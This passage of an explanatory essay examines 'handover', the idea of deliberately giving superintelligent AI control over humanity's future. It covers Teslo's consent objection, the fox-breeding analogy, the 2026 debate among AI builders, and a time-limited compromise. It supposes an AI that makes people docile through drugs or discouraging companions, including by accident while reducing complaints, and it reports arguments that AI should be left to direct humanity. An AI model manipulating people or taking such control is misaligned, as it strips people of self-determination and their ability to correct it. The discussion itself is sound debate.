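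Human governments go bad far more often than that. But people have usually been able to replace them eventually, because even a tyrant needs soldiers and grows old. A population that had permanently lost control could not replace the machine, so even a very reliable machine could be a worse choice over the long run than an unreliable parliament. Someone who cares mostly about the next fifty years might reasonably prefer the machine.

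EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) summarises Teslo's related point that people who gave up oversight could no longer know whether the machines were still acting in their interests. They might still notice if food stopped arriving, but they would be much less likely to notice a slow change in what their children learned or how many children they had.

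### People altered to be content

The pet comparison's last claim, that keepers may alter the animals they keep, raises the hardest problem. Kaczynski thought that even a kind elite would have to engineer people, biologically or psychologically, to remove or redirect their desire for power over their own lives. He granted that these people might be happy but denied that they would be free.

Breeding can change an animal's wishes quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest silver foxes in an experiment. By the tenth generation, according to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. Ten human generations would take about 250 years, so a machine with the goal of making people docile would get faster results from drugs, or from companions that gently discouraged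 ambition. A system with the sole goal of reducing complaints could also make people docile unintentionally, if it learned that people with fewer ambitions complain less.

Someone who thinks only happiness matters would see nothing wrong with this. A contented fox in a cage is probably better off than a frightened one. But people altered in this way, like Williamson's patients, would report being happy almost no matter how they were treated.

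Parents and schools also shape what children want without their consent. But a decent education leaves children able to reject what they learned, and many do. A similar test for machines could be whether people who lived with them could still come to dislike the arrangement, say so, and change it. Another reader of the Forethought essay quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on a marsh pheasant that has to walk a hundred steps for a drink but would rather not live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king. That pheasant can tell the difference between the marsh and the cage, but its descendants might not be able to after enough generations of careful breeding.

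### The dispute over handover

Until recently, this was mostly a question for philosophers and novelists. In November 2026, people who build AI began arguing about it publicly under the name *handover*, which means deliberately giving an AI system control over humanity's future. Teslo, who had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she wrote her essay, was surprised that many people there regarded handover as one of the better outcomes. Humans would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

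Teslo discusses a recent essay by Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity. If the AI really were wiser and kinder than any government, refusing its help could lead to many deaths. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was wiser and kinder, but her objection about consent would remain even if someone could.

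It is hard to say how common Alexander's view is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the general public strongly opposes it. The estimate is one writer's impression, not a survey result.

According to Mills, some employees at Anthropic think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer, it makes sense for humans to drive much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free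 will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Williams is not convinced, and cites Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

The example of the cars supports less than it seems to. A city could let machines do all the driving and still vote on where roads go, how fast cars may travel, and whether to close the centre to traffic, whereas handover in Teslo's sense would hand those decisions to machines too.

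Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks that handover is deeply unwanted but that its opponents have no workable alternative except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he argues that the other proposals he knows of would either lead to something worse or soon fall apart.

One possible compromise is a handover with an end date, such as ten years of machine government followed by a vote on whether to continue. This would answer much of Pettit's objection, because people could take back the power they had given the machines. It would also give the next generation a say. But the vote would give people real control only if the machines were sure to accept the result and enough people still knew how to run a country after ten years without practice.
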